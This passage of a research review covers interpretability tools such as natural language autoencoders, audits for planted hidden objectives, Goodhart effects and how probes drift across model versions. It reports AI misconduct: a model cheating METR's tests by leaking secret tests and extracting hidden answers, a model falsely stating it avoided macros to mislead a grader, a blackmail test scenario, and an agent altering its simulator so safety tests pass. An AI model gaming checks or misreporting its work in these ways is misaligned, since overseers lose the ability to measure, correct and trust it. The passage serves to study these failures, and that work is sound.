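Whether a model has detected a test is harder to predict from the text alone, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect one and may not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, reports such signs in 26% of problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure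 tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations.

These changes show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this may not be a belief about being tested, because an activation that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA descriptions also mentioned awareness of being tested less often than the model's written reasoning did. The sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. The absence of something from a set of descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

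### Editing the internal state

An intervention can show that an internal state affects behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier experiment as their standard, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers identified an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed it and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", as predicted. The prediction would probably have failed if the first feature had represented something else.

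NLAs make such experiments easy to set up, because researchers can edit the description instead of searching for the right direction among thousands of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that second line, the NLA's description already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. Then they changed the activation at the line break from h to

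h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were incoherent. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding a direction to the activation, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

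Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that did not mention the answer it was meant to produce. The system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, though without the code it always gave an odd one. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token and added the resulting direction to the activation at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than when the researchers added a random vector.

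Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld argue that the added vector may work like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Small changes to the prompt also altered how often the model gave even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with the public version of the model.

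An intervention also tests only the words that researchers edit. The description that mentioned rabbits quoted a line, about wearing a white jacket, that was not in the prompt. Changing the rhyme gave no reason to trust that quotation.

### Maps that can align anything

Intervention tests can become uninformative if the map between the network and its supposed meaning is flexible enough. This problem arises in causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if, under a map between their states, changes to one correspond to changes in the other.

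Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers propose that it adds the first two, then the third. The intermediate sum is 3 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. Replacing the intermediate sum in the first calculation with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, researchers find the part of its activations that they think holds the intermediate sum, copy that part from the second run into the first, and check whether the output is 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

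The intermediate sum may be spread over many neurons, so researchers apply an invertible function to the activation, swap some of the resulting coordinates and then apply the inverse. Most studies allow only linear functions, which make each coordinate a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if there is no limit on the function that maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can lead to every possible output. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible function can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer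 and map that answer to an activation that makes the network output it.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers found maps that reached 100% accuracy on this task for language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that couldn't do the task.

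This is a form of Quine's indeterminacy, but it applies even to tests that change the network's state. It also shows why the mere existence of φ is a weak result. If φ can be any function, a perfect match can reveal more about φ than about the system.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the triviality result, because a linear function can't compute the algorithm itself in this way. But the restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some nonlinearly. A linear map could therefore fail even when the network uses the concept. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow in exchange for greater accuracy.

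If a map of a certain complexity fits a trained network but no equally complex map fits an untrained one, the difference must come from what the network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps could reach perfect accuracy as training progressed. This suggests that training makes the algorithm easier to find in the network, even though a complex enough map could have found it at the start.

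The theorem doesn't directly cover NLAs, which must describe activations in a limited amount of readable text. But their verbalisers and reconstructors are whole language models, which are far more flexible than linear maps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser might infer things the activation does not contain. The same flexibility might let it find information stored in ways a linear probe would miss.

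### Audits for a planted objective

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can compare an auditor's conclusion with a known answer. The most studied example is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its planted objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

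In the original audit, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

Later audits replaced the human teams with AI agents. Some agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a small number of learned features. In early work, they succeeded with it only when its training data included the documents about the Oxford study. The tool may therefore have worked mainly by helping agents search for incriminating documents, which would be little help with an objective that no particular document caused.

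Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that advantage by training an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on general text. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and use various combinations of tools. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting reward models' biases. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated on 22 examples.

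Anthropic reports that agents without access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it contained chocolate and found NLA descriptions that linked the choice to known reward-model biases. The NLAs helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but did not help them find significantly more of those behaviours.

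Agents given only the first stage of training data, which included the Oxford documents, did better than agents given all of it. Agents with all the data tended to search the later stages, where they expected misalignment to originate. Those with only the first stage usually found the documents almost at once with an ordinary search for "reward model", and NLAs gave no further benefit.

Because the success rate is low, developers learn little from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose they think a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden objective, and that an audit would find such an objective 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.425/0.925, or about 46%. The success rate also doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

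It is also uncertain whether the NLA was reading the objective from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the verbaliser from a copy of the model with the planted objective, so its parameters already contained information about the Oxford study. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a verbaliser can answer from such knowledge. There is some evidence that the activations mattered too, because NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. Either source would be useful to an auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective, but determining whether that objective is affecting a particular answer requires information from the activations.

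### From planted objectives to unplanted ones

An audit that fails to find a planted objective exposes a weakness in the method. A method that succeeds may still miss objectives that arise by themselves, because planting can make an objective easier to find. The Haiku variant learned from documents that described its biases in plain English, and the auditor had to discover that description. An objective that emerged through trial and error might have no name and match no human concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe it even if other tools can detect it.

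The planted objective also explained dozens of behaviours. The fitted utilities of ordinary language models vary with the task, so an auditor looking for one goal may find a different one in each context, or attribute behaviours with several causes to a single goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to confirm what NLAs suggest. Šekrst and Geld point out that, for hidden objectives, the only known answers are the ones researchers planted. In a deployed model, a plausible but false account could therefore go uncorrected, just as a human simulator's answers could satisfy its evaluators.

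NLAs have helped to explain at least one behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language. They later found such data, which confirmed the hypothesis independently of the NLA. But the hypothesis concerned the cause of a visible error, which is easier to confirm than a concealed objective.

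In a case closer to a hidden motive, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model had written nothing about one. Researchers could test this account with the method they used for the reward, by editing the grader out of the description and checking whether the false line disappears. If it did, that would show that something tied to the grader affected the model's choice to add the line, but not whether the model misleads graders only in tasks like this one or would deceive people for other reasons.

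## What a translation error costs once it is optimised

A translation that passes its tests may still contain errors. These may do little harm while people only use the translation to describe a system's plans, but they can do much more when the system searches for the plan that scores highest, because the search favours plans that the errors make look better than they are. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The harm can grow with optimisation even if the system, its environment and what people want stay the same.

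### Leaving out something people value

Suppose the SmartVault has 10 units of power to divide between guarding the diamond (a) and ventilating the building (b). The owner's utility is U = √a + √b, so she values both, with diminishing returns. The person who translated her wishes into an objective forgot ventilation, so the system maximises a alone.

| Guarding (a) | Ventilation (b) | Proxy | U |
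|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The system first uses 2 spare units, which helps the owner. After that, it can improve the guarding only by taking power from the ventilation. The proxy rises throughout, so nobody watching it could tell when U started to fall.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this problem. The world has several attributes that people want more of, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system pushes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes towards its highest possible value. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

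The resulting loss may be modest. The owner never does worse than 3.16, because ventilation can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss has no limit if two conditions hold. First, for any given level of utility, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose b could go below zero, as a bank balance can, and U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b), with a + b still at most 10. Moving from (10, 0) to (20, −10) would improve the proxy by 10 and lower U from about −1 to about −22,000.

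One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. With b held at 4, the system stops at (6, 4), close to the owner's ideal of (5, 5), where U is 4.47. But someone who forgot the ventilation is unlikely to list it among the things to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large, unknown set of attributes.

People could also keep changing the proxy. At (6, 4), an extra unit of ventilation is worth more to the owner than an extra unit of guarding, so she could tell the system to maximise b for a while. Regular updates like this guarantee improvement as long as the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and takes from omitted attributes only what it needs. Without the second requirement, the system might wreck the ventilation for a tiny gain in guarding, and the only safe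 choice would be to switch it off at once. The owner must also notice what the proxy omits, and the system must not stop her from correcting it.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still lead to the worst possible behaviour if one score is slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance ε of reaching a middle state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. People want the highest average reward per step.

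Let ε be 1% and M be 103. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 103 − 1 = 102 points, or 1 point per step. The middle state is unpleasant in itself but valuable because it is one step from the goal. Measured by future rewards relative to the long-run average, it is worth 100 points more than the common state.

| | Common state | Middle state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
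| True reward | 0 | −1 | 103 |
| Value, including what the state leads to | 0 | 100 | 102 |
| Proxy: 97% reward, 3% value | 0 | 2.03 | 102.97 |

The proxy's scores are all within about 3 points of the true rewards. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns (2.03 + 102.97)/102, or about 1.03 points per step, while waiting in the middle state earns 2.03. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore waits there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. If only 1% of value had been mixed in, the agent would still have completed the cycle. But Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed, nonzero degree of mixing produces the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

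Such mixing can easily arise when people compare short clips of behaviour, because they judge a clip partly by where it seems to be heading. A learning method that assumes they judge only the clip's contents will treat value as reward. In a 2018 experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Potential shaping avoids this problem because it also penalises the agent for leaving a rewarded state.

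The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can only rarely reach the goal but can easily stay in a state that is promising but unrewarding. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist might keep repeating the one-minute exercise and never build up to longer ones.

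### How much a safe objective has to specify

The same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, then asked in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) how much information about people's wishes a proxy would need before a very capable system could safely maximise it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In their setup, designers fix the objective in advance, and the system then learns how its environment works and finds the plan that scores highest.

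One definition of catastrophe uses an untrained system as its baseline. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective is likely to do worse, because it is competent enough to rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels.

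Their main theorem says that a proxy can keep average performance above the threshold only if

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ v).

Here I is the number of bits the proxy contains about what people want, and p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome. V† is the threshold, and v is slightly above the average result of maximising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so designers who relied on such choices would need at least 4 million of them.

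The factor 1/p appears because identifying one good outcome isn't enough when the system probably can't achieve it. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, designers need to identify about a million good outcomes before they can expect one to be attainable.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues believe realistic requirements are far beyond reach, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. The conclusion that a safe objective is impractical depends on these rough guesses.

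The theorem depends even more on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human values have more structure than that, since a rule such as "the diamond is still in the vault" distinguishes between countless outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped and those in the same group have equal scores. They argue that the requirement remains huge if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But scores are still independent between groups, whereas a rule about the diamond applies across all of them. The theorem is best read as a warning about the parts of human values that no short rule captures.

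Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could fix that loophole after seeing it, but the researchers argue that there are too many others to list in advance. Their result doesn't cover objectives that people keep updating. It also leaves open what happens with systems that stop learning before deployment, which may not be maximising any objective by then.

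### When harder optimisation still helps

Some errors do limited damage however hard a system optimises. Suppose a system scores many plans and picks the highest-scoring one. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error.

| Error in the scores | True value of the best-scoring plan out of 100 | Out of a million |
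|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Normal, as variable as the true values | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Enormous and varied, but in only one plan in 10,000 | 2.5 | About 0 |

If errors are normally distributed, about half of any high score reflects true value, so a longer search still finds better plans. Rare, enormous errors hardly matter among 100 plans, because there is only a 1% chance that any of them contains one. Among a million plans, about 100 contain one, and the plan with the largest error scores highest whatever its true value.

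A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error determines whether extreme optimisation is useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise describes optimisation going from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

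These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the goal G and the error ξ are normally distributed around 0, the expected value of G when the score is m is

m · (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov(G, ξ)).

Expected true value always rises with the score if the goal varies more than the error. But if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score comes with an average loss of 0.25 points of true value. A negative covariance is plausible when plans score well by sacrificing something the proxy ignores. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Selecting for a high score then drives the goal to its minimum.

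Developers often limit optimisation with a Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in direct preference optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this works well if the errors are independent of true value and light-tailed. Relaxing the penalty then lets true value rise without limit, provided true value has no upper bound.

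With heavy-tailed errors, a model can gain a large reward while hardly changing its behaviour. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t². A model that produces an error of over a million points once in every 100,000 answers raises its average score by at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take a divergence of at least 50. A divergence penalty just large enough to prevent the change in the normal case would therefore do almost nothing to prevent the change in the heavy-tailed case.

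Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for bizarre inputs with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of over 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the errors of real reward models probably aren't independent of true value, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Capping the reward would rule out this particular failure.

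Limiting optimisation also helps in the setting of the catastrophe theorem. Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy improves on acting without knowledge if the system optimises it gently enough, however few bits designers can convey. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof doesn't specify which proxy to use or how gently to optimise it.

### Measured overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation increases. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, then optimised language models against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

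They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. The gold score rose and then fell, and the curve depended on the method:

- picking the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the answer with the highest proxy score from about 150 would give the maximum gold score, 1. Picking from 60,000 would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score to 0.66. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

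Larger proxies and more training data made overoptimisation less severe. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. A penalty on divergence worked like stopping early, holding the model at an earlier point on the curve without raising the curve. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings. They also calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh judgements during optimisation should raise the final score, if each new proxy is as good as the last.

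Independent normal noise in the proxy would not by itself have made the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the proxy's failure mainly to answers unlike those in its training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the outputs.

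These experiments used a model in place of human judges, so they don't measure any gap between what people approve and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Passing the scorer without doing the task

By 2026, models were exploiting their scorers often enough to disrupt efforts to measure their abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, and in another it extracted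 hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR likewise judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

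Even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success, or too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

The evaluation shows that the gap can be very large even in a domain where checking is supposed to be easy, though unlike the 2022 curves, it doesn't trace how the gap grows with optimisation. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. If later models appear to cheat much less, they may really be cheating less, or they may have learned to avoid detection.

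### Is a 95% accurate dictionary enough?

In his dispute with Wentworth over translation, Shah thought slow systems and reversible actions might eliminate about 95% of the problems. People could then use such a system to design one that eliminated perhaps 99%, and repeat the process until almost no risk remained. The early systems would be less competitive for a while.

Wentworth doubted that an imperfect translation could be used to correct itself. Suppose an English speaker uses a 95% accurate dictionary to ask a Korean friend for help. The speaker could ask how the friend would express something, or how the speaker should express it. These questions are nearly the same, and a friend will usually give the same answer to both. An AI system may answer them differently, because what it would say to get its way need not be what the person ought to say, and the dictionary may not be precise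 enough to show which question the person has asked. Wentworth's more general point was that if the available data determine something only to within 5%, clever processing of the same data won't reduce the error, so people need some other source of truth.

Shah's answer was to try things, see whether the system did what people wanted, and unplug it and start again if it didn't. He admitted that this seemed to require a person to check whenever the system did something completely new. That struck him as wrong, though he couldn't say why.

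Wentworth replied that the most dangerous mistranslations produce the expected result almost every time, so trial and error provides few examples of the failures people most need to see. He also expected rare cases to hold most of the economic value. A system that handled 95% of problems might deliver less than 10% of the value, and so be little help in designing its successor. Accuracy might then rise from 95% to 96%, then to 96.5%, and if the gains kept halving, it would never pass 97%. Shah intuitively expected faster progress but said he had no good argument for it. Wentworth still thought the strategy worth trying, as long as nobody relied heavily on it without a reliable way to check that it was working.

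The dictionary's usefulness depends partly on what the system does with it. Suppose a translation fails in one case in 10,000. A thousand random tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A system that carries out a million ordinary tasks will run into it about 100 times, and people can learn from those failures if they notice them and can undo the damage, as Shah hoped. If the system instead searches a million plans for the highest score, the translation will fail on about 100 of them, and if those failures raise the score, the system will choose one of those plans every time.

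## How a correct translation goes out of date

Suppose the SmartVault's owner has a translation map φ that is accurate today, and has checked that the system's objective V ranks plans the same way as U∘φ. A year later, the same map may mislead her. Further training may have changed what the system's variables stand for, so φ no longer translates them correctly. The system may now pursue something else, in which case φ is still right but V no longer follows U∘φ. The world may have changed so that one of her concepts no longer refers to a single thing, or what she wants may have changed. Correcting for one of these changes may not correct for the others.

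### Further training moves the representations

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat or reasoning model, and they keep releasing new versions. People who build a translator for one version want to reuse it for the next.

The simplest translator is a linear probe, which gives an activation x the score w·x + b and answers "yes" if the score is positive. If a later version of the model represents the same concept along a different direction, the old w no longer lines up with it. Suppose the "yes" and "no" activations form two round clouds of equal size. If the line between their centres turns by an angle θ, the separation measured by the old probe falls to cos θ of its original value, which is 87% at 30° and zero at 90°.

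In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a model DeepSeek trained on examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The test prompts used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On the base models, the probes rated a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 88% to 93% of the time. On the successors, this figure changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°.

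On the DeepSeek models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angles predicted. Part of the rotation was probably in directions perpendicular to w, which don't affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one for whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by comparable amounts. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and Tsatsos recommends testing the probe directly. The result covers only Qwen and Llama models and one way of training a reasoning model.

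How well a probe transfers also depends on where in the text it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their final versions. The probes lost very little at the positions of the text itself, but they transferred only partly at the position where the model forms its answer, and for one model on one set of texts hardly at all. A translator can therefore remain accurate about what a model has read but become unreliable about what it is about to answer.

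The dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders learn can go out of date without any obvious sign. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Reconstruction was only 7% to 8% worse. But on 13% to 17% of tokens, the base and chat models' activations for the same text differed substantially, and so did the features. Each dictionary uses 100 features at a time, and the reported overlap implies that the two models typically shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes how a model uses existing concepts rather than creating new ones. A label based on a feature's behavior in the base model may therefore be wrong about when that feature is active in the chat model, even though the dictionary still fits.

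Re-fitting the dictionary does not always restore its usefulness. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models for five generations, each only on text written by the previous generation. They trained comparison copies on the same amount of real text. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the original dictionary's accuracy fell further below its accuracy on the comparison copies with every generation. On Gemma-2-2B, it stayed accurate in an early layer but deteriorated badly in a late one. Further training of the dictionary closed most of the reconstruction gap on both models. On Pythia, however, probes limited to one, two or five features still did worse than on the comparison copies, while probes that used every feature did about as well.

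For example, suppose one feature is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the lights are on and 0 otherwise. A new dictionary might replace them with their sum and their difference. The new pair reconstructs the activation equally well, and anyone who reads both features can recover the diamond feature by adding them and halving the result. But someone who reads only the sum and sees a 1 can't tell whether the diamond is there with the lights off or the vault is empty with the lights on.

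The loss was not consistent on Gemma, and training a model on its own writing is harsher than an ordinary update. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts, was more than twice that of the comparison model. The experiment still shows that a re-fitted dictionary can pass a reconstruction test even though its individual entries have become harder to use.

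Natural language autoencoders have kept working after at least light fine-tuning of the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied published verbalisers to 12 fine-tuned copies of the models they came from. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. On identical text that contained none of the three words, they named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for every copy. The verbalisers' own training, which Li and colleagues had shown to be a source of descriptions in other methods, cannot explain it either, because it did not include these copies. However, the fine-tuning added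 relatively few parameters, and a common noun is easy to put into words.

Running the translator on a fixed set of cases with known answers after every update can reveal this kind of drift. People who use a model over the internet may need to run this check on a schedule, because they may not know when the model has been updated. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which an effect averaged 1.18 in May but was zero in all eight June runs, with the same protocol and the same named version of GPT-4o. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, which is an inference from a single case.

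### The system pursues something else

A system can seem to acquire a new objective when its objective has not changed. This happens in goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in situations where the two differ. Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical case, a maze agent that might be looking for doors or for red things. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated a real case in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the end.

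Training did little to prevent this, because the two goals earned the same reward. If the coin had been somewhere else in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 0.1% of its reward.

Nothing inside such an agent changes when the coin moves, so comparing its activations before and after release can't expose the problem. Developers have to break the coincidence on purpose, which they can do only if they have thought of it. An observer likewise had to change the odds of x and y to tell two objectives apart.

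Further training can also change a system's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow, non-harmful task makes it behave harmfully elsewhere. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose a mechanism in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* and test it on several models. A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions representing them overlap. Suppose the directions for a feature the task needs and a harmful feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3. If training pushes activations 10 units along the first direction, they also move 3 units along the second, even though no example rewarded that. This explains how a change in behaviour can spread, but it doesn't show that the model has adopted a new objective that holds in every context.

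Developers can look for such changes during training. The method in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) averages a model's activations over 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint, measures how far the average has moved along seven directions that represent traits, and uses this movement to predict misalignment. The directions come from the base model, so the method depends on them keeping the same meaning during fine-tuning. If the representations drift too, a harmless rearrangement could look like a change in character, or a real change could go undetected.

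Another option is to subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and describe the difference in words, as in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Nobody has to choose the traits in advance, but the method needs a control because some descriptions appear regardless of what changed. In a check on fine-tuned copies of one Qwen model, each with its own target word, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of copies with other target words.

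### The world pulls a concept apart

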